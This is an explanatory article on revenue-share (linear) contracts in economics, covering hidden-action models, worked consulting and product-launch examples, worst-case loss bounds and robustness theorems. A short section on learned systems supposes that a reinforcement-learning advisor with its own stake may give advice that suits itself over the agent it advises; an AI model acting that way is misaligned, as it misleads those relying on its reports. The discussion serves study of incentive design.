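# Paying an information provider a share of the revenue: linear contracts when outputs are hard to verify

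## What is a revenue-share contract, and why is information hard to buy?

A revenue-share contract pays someone a fixed fraction of the money their work brings in, and nothing else. Economists call it a linear contract because pay plotted against revenue is a straight line through zero. A sales agent on a 10% commission works under one, as does a consultant who takes a cut of what the client earns by following the advice. A client can count the agent's sales, but she usually cannot tell whether the consultant did any research, whether he reported what he found, or what would have happened if she had done the opposite.

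Contract theory, the branch of economics that studies such arrangements, describes them as a relation between a principal, who pays for something, and an agent, who supplies it at his own cost. Moral hazard means that the agent can choose an action that the principal cannot see and would not have chosen. Bengt Holmström in 1979, and Sanford Grossman and Oliver Hart in 1983, developed the standard model of this problem, called the hidden-action model.

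### The hidden-action model

Carroll (2021), in *Contract Theory*, sets out a version simple enough to solve by hand. An action is a pair: a probability distribution over output y (the revenue), and a cost c that falls on the agent. Events run in this order:

1. The principal commits to a payment rule w, which fixes a payment w(y) for every level of output.
2. The agent accepts, or declines and takes his outside option, the payoff he can get elsewhere.
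3. If he accepts, he picks an action. The principal does not see which.
4. Output follows, with the probabilities that belong to the action, and both sides observe it.
5. The principal pays w(y) and keeps y − w(y).

In this model, output is contractible but the action is not. Something is contractible when both sides can observe and prove it, so payment can depend on it.

The agent chooses the action that maximises his expected payment minus his cost, E[w(y)] − c. The principal's expected payoff is E[y − w(y)]. The payment cancels when the two are added, leaving the surplus, E[y] − c, which is the value produced minus the agent's cost. Dütting, Feldman and Talgam-Cohen (2026) point out in *An Introduction to Contract Theory for Computer Scientists* that a contract both divides the surplus and, through the agent's choice of action, determines its size. The first best is the highest surplus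 that any available action yields. A principal who could see actions and costs, and could dictate the action, would reach it.

A linear contract sets w(y) = αy for some fraction α between 0 and 1. The agent maximises αE[y] − c. He bears the whole cost of his effort but collects only the fraction α of the benefit, so he may turn down worthwhile work unless α is 1.

### A launch decision

Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Minimum-Regret Contracts for Principal-Expert Problems*, apply this to bought advice. In their example, a company can carry out any of several projects but knows little about market research, so it turns to the faculty of a nearby business school. In a simpler version that is enough for most purposes, a company can launch a product, which earns +200 or −200 with equal chance, or not launch it, which earns 0. Without information, either choice is worth 0 on average. An expert can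 find out which outcome the launch would have, at a cost of c = 16. The company would then launch only in the good case, which happens half the time, so it would earn 100 on average. This gain is the value of information, v. Surplus is v − c = 84 with the study and 0 without it, so the first best is 84.

Now let the company offer the expert a share α of whatever the decision earns. If he studies the market and reports honestly, he expects 100α − 16. If he skips the study he expects 0 whatever he recommends, because the share runs both ways: a blind recommendation to launch brings him 200α or costs him 200α with equal chance. The study is worth his while when 100α is at least 16. A principal who knew the cost would offer exactly 16%. She would pay 32 after a launch and nothing otherwise, 16 on average, and keep 84, the whole of the first best. (At exactly 16% the expert is indifferent. Dütting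 and colleagues follow the usual convention that an indifferent agent does what the principal prefers.)

But the principal doesn't know that the study costs the expert 16. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, she never learns what information the expert could get, what it would cost, or what he ended up spending. If she offers 10%, the expert does not study and she earns 0, while at 30% she gets the study but pays 30 for something that cost 16. Asking him the cost doesn't help much, because if his pay rises with the cost he states, he has a reason to overstate it. The worst-case arguments for a fixed share also start from this general kind of ignorance.

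### Selling the firm

The principal can reach the first best without seeing the agent's action by selling the agent the whole output for a flat upfront fee. The agent's share is then α = 1.

Carroll's proof sets the fee at s* − u, where s* is the first-best surplus and u is the agent's outside option. An agent who takes an action with surplus s ends up with s − s* + u. Since s* and u are constants, he picks the action with the highest surplus. This leaves him with exactly u, so he is willing to accept the contract. The principal gets s* − u. She cannot do better under any contract, because the two payoffs together never exceed s* and the agent will not take less than u.

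With an outside option of 0, the company in the launch example would sell the product to the expert for 84. He would study the market, launch if the news was good, and expect 100 − 16 − 84 = 0. But half the time the news would be bad, and he would have spent 84 on a product he won't launch and 16 on the study. The other half he would be 100 ahead. Carroll gives two main reasons why such contracts are often unrealistic. The agent may be risk averse, and prefer steadier pay even at a lower average. Or he may have limited liability, which means he can never be made to pay the principal, either because he doesn't have the 84 or because the law forbids the charge. A further obstacle in the launch example is that 84 is the right price only if the study costs 16. If it cost 30, the expert would refuse the deal, and if it cost 2, the company would have sold for 14 too little.

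*Contracting for LLM Delegation* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026) studies a client whose provider privately chooses which language model to run and how much text to let it generate. The client pays a share α of the output's value plus a flat amount β. The provider receives β whatever he does, so it doesn't affect his choices. If β can be negative, meaning the provider pays the client a fee, surplus rises with α up to 1, so the client sells the task outright and recovers the entire surplus through the fee. If β cannot be negative, the client would spend money on a positive β without getting any extra effort, so the best β is 0 and the contract is a pure revenue share.

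That result requires output that never falls below zero, which is true of accuracy on a test but not of a product launch. In the launch example, limited liability also undermines the share as an incentive to study. Suppose the company excuses the expert from his part of any loss. If he recommends a launch without studying, he earns 200α half the time and nothing the other half. That averages 100α, the same as he would earn by studying, but without the effort. Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that negative outcomes rule out linear contracts for experts with limited liability, but add that this isn't a concern when the principal can always choose an option that yields 0. In the launch example, that option protects an honest, informed expert from owing anything, because he never recommends a bad launch, but it doesn't deter an expert from guessing.

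So the 16% contract needs an expert who could lose 32 (16% of 200) if a launch failed. This demands much less of him than a fee of 84, since he would lose the 32 only after a reckless recommendation. If he has no money, the company can cover the possible loss by adding a flat 32 to his share. He then gets 64 after a successful launch, 32 if there is no launch, and 0 after a failure. No cheaper set of non-negative payments works. Compared with always saying "launch", the study changes the outcome only in the bad half of cases, so "no launch" must pay at least 32 more than a failed launch to cover the study's cost of 16. By the same reasoning, a success must pay at least 32 more than "no launch". The company's average payment rises from 16 to 48, and it keeps 52 of the 84, even though this calculation assumes it knows the cost.

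### What the buyer of information cannot check

*Expert Incentives under Partially Contractible States* (Xia, 2025) explains why motivating an expert, such as a market researcher, differs from ordinary moral hazard. A worker's effort makes good outcomes more likely, but an expert's effort doesn't change the state of the world. A product is equally likely to sell whether or not anyone has studied its market. A bonus for every product that turns out to have a good market therefore gives the expert no reason to do research. The incentive has to come from how his pay varies with his report.

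In the launch example, a successful launch happens half the time whether the expert studies or always says "launch" without looking, so success is no evidence of work. The two experts differ only in the other half of cases, where the diligent one stops the launch and the lazy one lets it fail.

How much this hurts the principal depends on what she can verify. Oesterheld and Conitzer note that the problem would be easy if she could observe the provider's effort, meaning the hours and expenses. She could then reimburse the costs and add a small bonus tied to her own net gain. In the launch example, she would pay little more than 16. But reading, thinking and looking things up leave little that an outsider can audit, so a padded invoice is hard to tell from an honest one.

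The principal can sometimes check whether the report itself is true, because some findings come with hard evidence. Xia describes a group of papers that assume such evidence and let payment depend on the findings. A company in that position could pay 16 on delivery of the evidence and ignore how the expert spent his time. Much paid advice can't be checked this way. Whitmeyer and Zhang (2025) consider investors who pay for stock picks and bettors who ask for winners at the race track, where only the adviser's incentives keep him truthful. A revenue share helps here to the extent that the expert gains from the same choices as the principal, but an expert who is honest about the best option may still misreport the odds.

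Forecasts about rejected options are also hard to check. If the expert advises against the launch and the company listens, nobody finds out whether the product would have sold. In Oesterheld and Conitzer's model, pay can therefore depend on the report and on the outcome of the chosen project, but not on what another project would have earned. Some researchers have the principal occasionally choose at random to test the forecasts for options that looked worse, although this sometimes means taking a bad one.

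In some settings, the company can learn how an option it rejected would have turned out. *Three Tiers and Thresholds* (Keppo and Li, 2025) studies venture capital and private equity firms, which can observe the outcome of an investment even after declining it and so can reward a sound refusal as well as a good purchase. *Robust incentives for information acquisition* (Carroll, 2019) assumes that the true state is revealed afterwards and that pay can depend on it. In the launch example, if the company could learn how a shelved product would have done, it could pay a penniless expert 32 whenever his advice proved right. An expert who guesses is right half the time and gets 16 on average. One who studies is always right and gets 32 − 16 = 16 after the cost of studying, so he is willing to study. The company keeps 68, which is 16 more than the 52 it keeps when it sees results only for the products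 it launches.

In all of these cases the principal learns how her choice turned out, but in others she learns too late or never. In Xia's example, a consultant predicts the long-term profitability of a new product. Profitability takes years to observe and the consultant wants to be paid sooner, so the firm has to base the payment on early sales, growth and customer satisfaction. *Monitoring experts* (Azrieli, 2021) lists cases in which the answer may never be known, such as a pollster's estimate of public sentiment or a referee's judgment of a paper. The two sides may also dispute the result, which matters a good deal when one of them keeps the books used to calculate the other's share. If payment can depend only on the expert's recommendation, then no payment in the launch example can motivate the expert to do the study, because the same recommendation earns the same pay with or without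 it. Azrieli's solution is to hire several experts and compare their reports.

### When the provider is a learned system

Little of this changes in form when the provider is a learned system, such as a language model, but it becomes important who or what receives the share. In *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, the share goes to the firm that runs the system. "Effort" is computing cost, the models don't change, and the share matters because the firm weighs revenue against its computing bill. The share can instead be part of the reward from which the system learns. In *Information and Contract Design for Repeated Interactions between Agents with Misaligned Incentives* (Sreenivas and Larson, 2026), one program, the Sender, observes the environment and advises another, the Receiver, which acts. Once the Receiver accepts a contract with share α, the Sender learns from its own reward plus α times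 the Receiver's, and the Receiver learns from the remaining 1 − α of its reward. The share then changes which behaviour training reinforces. Unlike the expert in the launch example, the Sender also has its own stake in what the Receiver does, so a small share may leave it with reason to give advice that suits itself.

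## How does a fixed share steer the agent, and how much is lost against the best contract?

In the launch example, the expert either studied the market or didn't. Most paid advisers can also choose how thoroughly to work, and a share of the revenue affects that choice too. Suppose a client hires a consultant to find savings in her budget. If he finds nothing she is no worse off than before, so output never falls below zero and the trouble with losses doesn't arise. He has three options:

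| Action | Possible saving | Chance of finding it | Expected saving R | Cost c | Surplus R − c |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Idle | none | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Quick look | 80 | 0.5 | 40 | 4 | 36 |
| Full study | 125 | 0.8 | 100 | 34 | 66 |

The client knows these figures but cannot see which action he takes. The first best is the full study, with a surplus of 66.

### What the consultant does at each share

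With a share α, the consultant expects αR − c from an action. Plotted against α, this is a straight line that starts at −c and has slope R. The line for idling is flat at zero. The line for the quick look starts at −4 and climbs slowly, while the line for the full study starts at −34 and climbs steeply. At any given α the consultant picks the action whose line is highest, so his expected payoff follows the upper edge of the lines, called the upper envelope. *Simple versus Optimal Contracts* (Dütting, Roughgarden and Talgam-Cohen, 2018) bases its analysis of linear contracts on this picture.

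The lines for two actions cross where the share equals the extra cost divided by the extra revenue. The quick look overtakes idling at 4/40 = 0.1, and the study overtakes the quick look at (34 − 4)/(100 − 40) = 0.5. The study also overtakes idling at 0.34, but this doesn't change the consultant's choice. A client who checked only whether the study would pay for itself might offer 34%. The consultant would then choose the quick look, because he would make 9.6 on it and only break even on the study.

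Steeper lines take over as α rises, so a larger share moves the agent only to actions with higher revenue, cost and surplus. At α = 1 he picks the action with the highest surplus. Some actions never reach the envelope. If the consultant could also do a medium study with an expected saving of 60 at a cost of 20, its surplus of 40 would be higher than the quick look's, but no share would make him choose it. At 50% it would earn him 10, while the actions on either side of it would each earn him 16.

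### What the client keeps

The client keeps (1 − α)R.

| Share α | Consultant's choice | Client keeps | Consultant's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Quick look | 36 | 0 |
| 0.34 | Quick look | 26.4 | 9.6 |
| just under 0.5 | Quick look | 20 | 16 |
| 0.5 | Full study | 50 | 16 |
| 0.6 | Full study | 40 | 26 |
| 1 | Full study | 0 | 66 |

Between switches, she pays more for the same work as the share rises, so her payoff falls in a straight line. At a switch, her payoff jumps up. The cheapest way to get an action is therefore the lowest share that produces it, and she needs to check only the switching points. Here, her payoff is 36 at a share of 0.1 and 50 at a share of 0.5, so the best linear contract pays half.

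Her payoff jumps from 20 to 50 at a share of 0.5. The gain of 30 equals the extra surplus of the study over the quick look (66 − 36). She gets all of it because the consultant makes 16 either way at that share.

Because of this payoff's shape, offering slightly too little can lose the client much more than offering slightly too much. A client who offers 51% keeps 49, but one who offers 49% keeps 20.4. In their survey, Dütting and colleagues call erring upward "safe", since a share slightly above the best one reduces the client's payoff only slightly. Contracts that set a separate payment for every outcome have no such simple rule about which way to err.

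### Why a bonus can beat a share

The client can do better than 50 by paying 42.5 if the consultant finds a saving of 125, and nothing otherwise. The study then earns him 0.8 × 42.5 = 34 on average, which just covers its cost. The quick look never finds a saving of 125, so it would lose him 4. He does the study, and she keeps 100 − 34 = 66, the whole first-best surplus.

The share does worse because it also pays for the quick look. At 50%, the consultant could take the quick look, collect 40 on a saving of 80, and make a profit of 16, so he will do the study only if it also earns him a profit of at least 16.

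This advantage exists only because the size of the saving shows how hard he worked. Suppose instead that the quick look found the same 125 as the study, but with a chance of only 0.32, so that its expected saving was still 40. The bonus would have to rise to 62.5, half of 125, to make the study worthwhile, and the client would again keep 50. When a job can bring in only nothing or one fixed sum, a bonus for success and a share of revenue are the same contract.

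The share, for its part, works the same in both versions, because it depends on each action's average revenue and cost and on nothing else about the odds. (This is also why a fixed share is the safest choice for a client who knows only the averages.)

With more outcomes, the best contract can pay the agent less for bringing in more revenue. The 2018 paper by Dütting and colleagues has an example with four actions and six possible revenues between 1 and 5.2. The optimal contract pays about 3.93 when revenue is 5, 2.04 when it is 5.1, and nothing when it is 5.2, so an agent who brought in 5.2 would want to hide some of it. The client keeps 2.95 under this contract. The best linear contract is a share of zero, which leaves her with the 2.01 that the agent's free action brings in. The optimal contract is therefore worth almost 50% more to her, provided she knows all the odds exactly and the agent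 can't tamper with the results.

### How large the loss can get

In the consultant example, the best contract earns the client 66/50 = 1.32 times as much as the best share. Dütting and colleagues ask how high this ratio can go, and answer in terms of the features of the job:

- With n available actions, the ratio is at most n, and some jobs come as close to n as one likes.
- If the highest expected revenue is H times the lowest, the ratio is at most of order log H, meaning that it grows no faster than a constant times the logarithm of H.
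- If the highest cost is C times the lowest, the ratio is at most of order log C.
- The number of possible outcomes gives no protection. With only three outcomes, the ratio can already be as large as one likes.

The upper limits on the loss hold even when the fixed share is compared with the first-best surplus, which no contract can beat. Since each limit applies on its own, a fixed share can do very badly only if the job has many actions, a huge spread of revenues and a huge spread of costs.

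The limit of n follows from the jumps in the client's payoff. As α rises, the agent moves from the least productive action on the envelope to more productive ones, and each switch raises the surplus by exactly as much as the client's payoff jumps. A jump can't exceed her payoff just after it, which can't exceed her payoff under the best share. The first-best surplus is the sum of at most n such gains, so it is at most n times her payoff under the best share. In the consultant example, the gains are 36 and 30, each below 50. Idling adds no surplus, so the limit there falls to 2.

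The ratio gets close to n only if every gain is about as large as the client's best payoff. The simplest case in the 2018 paper has two actions. One is free and brings in 1 for certain, and the other brings in 3 at a cost of 4/3. The agent switches to the costly action at a share of 2/3, which leaves the client 1, the same as she gets by paying nothing. A contract that pays 4/3 for an outcome of 3 and nothing for an outcome of 1 leaves her 5/3.

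To extend this to more actions, pick a small number ε and let action i bring in R = 1/ε^(i−1) at a cost of R − i + ε(i−1). The two-action case uses ε = 1/3. With ε = 0.1 and four actions, the figures are:

| Action | Revenue R | Cost c | Surplus | Share needed | Client keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 10 | 8.1 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| 3 | 100 | 97.2 | 2.8 | 0.99 | 1 |
| 4 | 1,000 | 996.3 | 3.7 | 0.999 | 1 |

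A client who pays by share gets exactly 1 from every action. A client who instead pays 996.3 for an outcome of 1,000, and nothing for any other outcome, keeps 3.7, and this amount approaches 4 as ε shrinks.

*New Perspectives in Online Contract Design* (Zuo, 2024) shows that when a task can only succeed or fail, choosing a share is the same problem as setting a price for buyers whose valuations the seller can't see. The fraction the client keeps corresponds to the price, and the agent's effort corresponds to the demand, because the agent puts in less effort when the client keeps more. The table above corresponds to a market in which every price brings in the same revenue, so no single price captures much of what the buyers are willing to pay.

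The revenues in the table have to grow by a large factor at every step. The gain at a switch is (1 − α) times the difference between the new revenue and the old. If the client never keeps more than 1, then 1 − α is at most 1 divided by the new revenue, so the gain is at most 1 minus the ratio of old revenue to new. A tenfold rise in revenue allows a gain of up to 0.9, and a doubling allows up to 0.5. If revenues rise as 1, 2, 3 and so on, the gains are at most 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on. With a hundred such actions, the first best is at most 5.2 times what the best share earns, which is far less than 100 times.

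Adding up these gains also explains the logarithm. For any sequence of revenues the total is at most 1 + ln H, where ln is the natural logarithm. So even if the most productive action brings in a thousand times as much as the least productive, the ratio is at most 7.9. (Dütting and colleagues get the same order of growth by sorting the actions into groups whose revenues differ by less than a factor of two.)

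The worst case is unusual. The agent in the table spends 996.3 to create a surplus of 3.7, and the last step multiplies both revenue and cost by about ten but adds only 0.9 to the surplus. The outcome also reveals which action he took, so a client free to write any contract faces no hidden action. The client who hires the consultant can lose much less, because revenue rises by a factor of 2.5 between the quick look and the study, which limits the ratio to 1.6.

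A slightly richer kind of contract would not remove the danger either. The 2018 paper also considers all contracts under which pay never falls as revenue rises, a natural requirement if the agent could otherwise hide results. For some jobs with n actions, the optimal contract still earns n − 1 times as much as the best of these.

### When the client does not know the agent's cost

To set the 42.5 bonus, the client must know that the study costs 34. *Bayesian Analysis of Linear Contracts* (Alon, Dütting and colleagues, 2023) studies a client who knows how much effort each action takes but not what a unit of effort costs the agent, only how likely each possible cost is. She may offer a menu of payment rules and let the agent pick one.

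Suppose the quick look takes 4 hours and the study 34, and the client knows only that the consultant's hourly cost c, which was 1 until now, is equally likely to be anything between 0 and 10. The bonus of 42.5 gets her the study only if c is at most 1, which happens a tenth of the time, so she expects 6.6. No other bonus paid only for a saving of 125 would bring her more than 7.4. With a 50% share, she gets the study when c is at most 1, the quick look when c is between 1 and 5, and nothing otherwise, so she expects 0.1 × 50 + 0.4 × 20 = 13. The share brought her less than the bonus when she knew the cost, 50 against 66, but now it brings her about twice as much as that bonus.

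No contract or menu can beat 13 here. To hire a consultant with hourly cost c, the client must offer terms that cheaper consultants would also accept, so each hour costs her more than c. Economists call this full amount the virtual cost, and it equals 2c when all costs from zero upwards are equally likely. Under a share α, the agent maximises αR minus his cost, which is equivalent to maximising R minus 1/α times his cost. A 50% share therefore makes him behave like an owner, someone who keeps all the revenue, whose effort costs twice as much. The client wants this behaviour because his virtual cost is also twice his actual cost. Alon and colleagues prove that the linear contract is exactly optimal for such a uniform distribution if the most expensive agent isn't worth hiring at his virtual cost.

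Most distributions don't fit this case exactly, so the main theorem gives an approximate guarantee. Choose a share α and a fraction q, and let c_q be the unit cost such that a fraction q of agents have lower costs. Suppose that agents with costs above c_q/α account for at least a fraction η of the expected first-best surplus. Alon and colleagues call this the small-tail condition, and it means that the lowest-cost agents must not account for nearly all the value. Under this condition, the share α earns the client at least (1 − α)ηq of the expected first-best surplus.

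The proof starts with the fraction q of agents who have the lowest costs. Under the share α, each of them behaves like an owner whose cost is at most c_q/α, and so brings in at least as much revenue as an owner with cost c_q/α would. That revenue is at least W, the surplus that owner would create. The client keeps a fraction 1 − α of the revenue, so she expects at least (1 − α)qW. Agents with costs above c_q/α create no more than W each. Together they account for a fraction η of the first best, so W is at least η times the first best. The client therefore expects at least (1 − α)qη times the first best.

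For particular distributions, a finer version of this argument gives better figures:

| Distribution of the agent's unit cost | What a linear contract earns |
|---|---|
| Starts at 0, higher costs never likelier than lower ones | At least 1/4 of the first best, and 1/2 of the optimal contract's payoff |
| Starts above 0, higher costs never likelier; agents up to three times the lowest cost create at most 1/3 of the surplus | At least 1/9 of the first best |
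| Normal, cut off at 0, standard deviation at least 1.77 times the mean | At least 1/3 of the optimal contract's payoff |
| Uniform from 0, most expensive agent not worth hiring at his virtual cost | All of the optimal contract's payoff |

These are lower bounds, and the client can get far more. In the consultant example the first best averages 26, so the client's 13 is half of it. The bound in the first row of the table is only a quarter, and the general formula gives less than 3% for any choice of α and q. Alon and colleagues advise against taking the constants too literally. They care more that the bounds don't depend on the number of actions, whereas with a known cost the loss can grow in proportion to that number.

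The argument fails when the client knows the agent's cost, because all the surplus then comes from one type of agent. No costlier agents create value, so η is zero for any share below 1. In the four-action job, an agent with a 50% share behaves as if his effort cost twice as much, so he takes only the free action. Even if his effort cost 1% more, the highest possible surplus would fall from 3.7 to 1.8.

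A wide range of possible costs doesn't guarantee that a share does well either. In an example from Alon and colleagues, an agent's cost can be anywhere between 1 and 100, but the job is so marginal that only agents with costs very close to 1 are worth hiring. The client then effectively knows the cost of any agent worth hiring, and a share can again lose a factor that grows with the number of actions. But the loss never exceeds a factor of n, whatever the distribution.

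All of this assumes that the agent has private information only about his cost. An expert often also knows better than the client how likely his work is to succeed. Alon and colleagues cite earlier work showing that when the agent privately knows both his costs and his odds of success, the loss from using a share can grow at least in proportion to the number of possible agent types, even if each type has only two actions.

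The optimal contract also has drawbacks in their model. Even with only two possible outcomes, the client may have to offer a menu of at least (n − 1)/2 payment rules. Her best expected payoff can also fall when agents' costs fall, because a low-cost agent can exploit payments she designed for someone else.

### When the client almost knows the cost

A little uncertainty about the agent's cost does little to improve how well a fixed share performs. Alon and colleagues consider a cost that equals 1 with probability 1 − ε and is otherwise drawn uniformly between 0 and 2. Their guarantee for a fixed share is a twelfth of the first best when ε = 0.5, and falls to one seventy-sixth when ε = 0.1.

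*Regret-Minimizing Contracts* (Bernasconi, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2024) studies a client who knows each action's cost up to a small error δ but has no probabilities for the possible costs. A contract's regret is the largest gap, over all the costs she considers possible, between what it earns her and what the best contract for those costs would earn. With revenues and costs scaled to lie between 0 and 1, the paper constructs a contract whose regret is at most 4√(2δ). It also describes jobs in which every contract, even a menu with random payments, has a regret of at least √(2δ)/4. So the best achievable regret shrinks with the square root of δ.

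Linear contracts don't achieve this rate, as Bernasconi and colleagues point out. In the consultant example, a client who knows the costs exactly could earn 66 with a bonus, but the best share earns her 50. Her regret is 16 even when δ is zero, so it can't approach zero as δ does.

A plain bonus fails for a different reason. If the study costs 35 when the client thought it would cost 34, the consultant turns down the 42.5 bonus and the client gets nothing. To fix this, Bernasconi and colleagues start from the contract that would be best for one plausible set of costs, then give the consultant a small fraction of whatever the client would have kept.

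Suppose the client believes that the study costs somewhere between 34 and 40. She takes the 42.5 bonus and adds 10% of the remainder. The consultant now gets 50.75 for a saving of 125 and 8 for a saving of 80. The study brings him 40.6 on average, so he does it at any cost in the range, and the client keeps 59.4. Her regret is at most 6.6. With a pure share she would have to pay 60% to be sure of the study, and her regret could reach 26. (In this small example she could also raise the bonus to 50 and do very slightly better. The advantage of adding a share is that it works for any job and any pattern of cost errors, with no need to work out which error matters.)

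The added share works by giving the agent a stake in the client's net gain. Errors in the costs of two actions can change his comparison between them by at most 2δ. If he receives a fraction α of her net gain, these errors can't lead him to an action that is worse for her by more than 2δ/α. The added share costs her at most α. The sum 2δ/α + α is smallest at α = √(2δ), which is where the square root comes from.

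No contract can avoid the square-root loss. Take a task that always succeeds if the agent is careful and succeeds 98% of the time if he isn't. Success is worth 1, and care costs him either nothing or 0.0002, but the client doesn't know which. To make care worthwhile at the higher cost, she must pay a bonus of 0.01 for success, fifty times the cost of care, because care raises his chance of earning the bonus by only two percentage points. If care turns out to be free, she has wasted 0.01. If she pays no bonus and care turns out to be costly, she gets 0.98 when she could have had 0.99. Buyers of information often face this kind of task, because a careless answer is often right.

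The guarantee of 4√(2δ) shows how fast regret shrinks as δ falls, but it is a poor estimate of the regret's size. With a study cost between 34 and 40, and revenue scaled so that 125 counts as 1, δ is 0.048 and the guarantee limits regret only to 1.24, which is more than the largest possible revenue. The actual regret of the bonus with a 10% share added is 6.6/125, or about 0.05.

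## Why is a fixed share the safest choice when the agent's options are unknown?

The client in the consultant example may be unsure what the study costs, but she knows that the consultant can only idle, take a quick look or do a full study. Buyers of expertise seldom know all of the provider's options. A consultant may know of a database the client has never heard of, or a way to get a passable result with hardly any work.

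Economists suspected early on that this kind of ignorance explains why plain shares are so common. Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom wrote in 1987 that linear rules are probably popular because they are robust, but that their model did not show this well. In that model, the agent works continuously, and his effort affects a total that also moves randomly. The principal sees the total's whole path, yet the best contract is a linear function of the final total. Carroll (2012), in *Robustness and Linear Contracts*, attributes this result to the model's steady structure over time. The agent's attitude to risk doesn't change as he gets richer, so the best incentives at each moment don't depend on what has happened before.

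Peter Diamond's 1998 model comes closer to the intuition. The agent chooses high or low effort and can then, with no further effort, choose any probability distribution of output that has the average for that effort level. A linear contract is optimal, but so are many others. Carroll considers it a strong assumption that there are only two effort levels, and another that the agent is completely free to choose the distribution.

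### What one known option guarantees

Carroll's own model, published in final form in 2015, assumes much less. The principal knows some of the agent's possible actions, but the agent may also have any others, and she assigns no probabilities to these. She ranks each contract by its guarantee, the lowest expected payoff it could bring her whatever else the agent can do. Both sides care only about expected payoffs, the agent has limited liability, and the lowest possible output is zero.

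Suppose the client knows of one study the consultant could do. It costs him 16 and finds a saving of 0, 100 or 200, with chances of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The average saving is 100, so the surplus is 84. If this were his only option, she could offer him 16% and keep all 84. But a 16% share of the study's saving leaves him nothing after his cost, on average, so he would drop the study for any free method that saves her even 1. A share of 16% therefore guarantees her nothing.

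A larger share protects her. Suppose the known action has expected output E and cost c, and the agent prefers some unknown action with expected output R and cost k.

1. He could have made αE − c from the known action, so αR − k is at least αE − c.
2. The cost k can't be negative, so αR is at least αE − c.
3. Dividing by α, R is at least E − c/α.
4. The principal keeps the fraction 1 − α, so she gets at least (1 − α)(E − c/α).

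For the study, this gives:

| Share α | Consultant's profit from the study | Least output he could prefer | Client's guarantee | Client keeps if he does the study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 84 |
| 0.2 | 4 | 20 | 16 | 80 |
| 0.3 | 14 | 46.7 | 32.7 | 70 |
| 0.4 | 24 | 60 | 36 | 60 |
| 0.5 | 34 | 68 | 34 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 64 | 80 | 16 | 20 |

The guarantee is exact because, at 40%, if he had a free method that saves slightly more than 60 on average, he would use it instead of doing the study, and she would be left with barely more than 36.

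The guarantee multiplies out to E + c − (αE + c/α). The best share minimizes the part in brackets, which is smallest when its two terms are equal, at α = √(c/E). The guarantee is then (√E − √c)². With E = 100 and c = 16, the share is 0.4 and the guarantee is (10 − 4)² = 36. If the principal knows several actions, she bases the share on the one that gives the highest guarantee.

The best share α guarantees her a fraction (1 − α)/(1 + α) of the known surplus, so she loses little by not knowing the agent's other options when the work costs little relative to the revenue it brings in. If the study cost 1 instead of 16, the best share would be 10% and would guarantee her 81 of the 99 in surplus, or 82%. At a cost of 16, the best share guarantees her only 43%.

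Limited liability makes the problem harder when output can be negative. The share then has to apply to the excess over the worst possible outcome, as Dütting and colleagues note. In the launch example the worst outcome is −200, so a penniless expert would get a share α plus a flat 200α, which is the 16% plus 32 from before. Measured from −200, the study brings in 300 on average, and the best share under the square-root rule guarantees (√300 − 4)² = 177. Subtracting the 200 leaves a loss of 23, so the company does better to hire nobody and get 0.

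### Why no other contract guarantees more

Carroll proved that no contract guarantees the client more than the best linear one. To see why, suppose the client pays a bonus of 100 for a saving of 200 and nothing for anything less. The study then earns the consultant 9, which is his expected payment of 25 minus his cost of 16. If he also has a free long shot that finds 200 slightly more than 9% of the time and nothing otherwise, he prefers it, and the client keeps only about 9 on average.

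Suppose she pays a 50% share instead. Her guarantee rises from 9 to 34, even though she still pays 100 for a saving of 200 and now also pays 50 for a saving of 100. Under both contracts she keeps at least 1 for every 1 she pays out, so she is sure of at least as much as the consultant is. He earns 9 from the study under the bonus and 34 under the share, because the share also pays him for a saving of 100. No bonus paid only for a saving of 200 guarantees her more than 9.5.

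The general proof turns any contract w into a linear one in the same way. Let u be the most the agent can earn from the actions the principal knows, and let v be the principal's guarantee. The contract is only of interest if v is positive.

1. All she knows about the agent's choice is that his expected pay will be at least u. Her guarantee v is therefore the lowest expected value of y − w(y) over all odds that give him at least u.
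2. A standard result in geometry, the separating hyperplane theorem, shows that such a guarantee always rests on a straight line. There are constants κ ≥ 0 and λ such that y − w(y) ≥ κw(y) + λ at every output y, and v = κu + λ.
3. Raise each payment until the two sides are equal. The new contract is w′(y) = (y − λ)/(1 + κ). It pays at least as much as w everywhere, so the agent can now earn some u′ that is at least u.
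4. Under w′ the principal's payoff is always κ times the payment plus λ, so she is sure of at least κu′ + λ, which is no less than v.
5. At y = 0 the inequality in step 2 forces λ to be zero or negative. So w′ is a share of 1/(1 + κ) plus a flat sum that is never negative. The flat sum doesn't affect what the agent does, and she can drop it.

In the bonus example, κ is 1 and λ is 0, which gives the 50% share. If every known action has some chance of producing every level of output, step 3 strictly raises the agent's earnings unless w was already linear, so only linear contracts are optimal.

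Carroll also warns about contracts that pay only for the best result. They are optimal under standard assumptions about effort, but the agent may have a method that takes slightly less effort, reaches the best result just as often, and otherwise produces nothing.

The theorem still holds under several changes to the model. Carroll gets the same result when the agent has at most one hidden action, provided that action can take almost any form. The argument fails if hidden actions must resemble the known ones. The worst case also relies on actions that produce output at no cost to the agent, which may be far-fetched. If the principal knows a minimum cost for each level of expected output, and these costs rise at least in proportion to output, a linear contract is still optimal, though other contracts may do equally well. If the two sides dislike risk, the linear relationship is between their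 utilities, not their monetary payoffs. Offering the agent a menu of contracts doesn't raise the principal's guarantee.

### When the client knows the averages but not the odds

Dütting and colleagues prove a second robustness result, for a principal who knows every action the agent can take, what each one costs and what it brings in on average, but not how likely each outcome is. They show that a linear contract gives her the best worst-case payoff across all outcome probabilities that fit those averages.

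A fixed share gives the principal the best guaranteed payoff when she knows each action's average output but not the odds of each output. She can't rule out that every action produces either nothing or the largest possible output, with probabilities that match its average. In that case only her payments for those two outputs matter, so any contract works like a flat sum plus a share of the output. If the share is negative, the agent puts in the least effort, and the principal would do better to pay nothing. If it is positive, she can drop the flat sum and lose nothing. So for any contract, some linear contract gives her at least as much as that contract's worst case, and she can count on this payoff because it is the same for all odds with the given averages.

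In the earlier example with a quick look and a full study, the bonus of 42.5 earned the client 66, compared with 50 from the best share, but she had to know the odds to set it. If the study found 80 more often and 125 less often, with the same average of 100, the bonus might no longer cover the cost of the study. The consultant would then do no work and the client would get nothing. The 50% share brings her 50 whatever the odds, as long as the average stays at 100.

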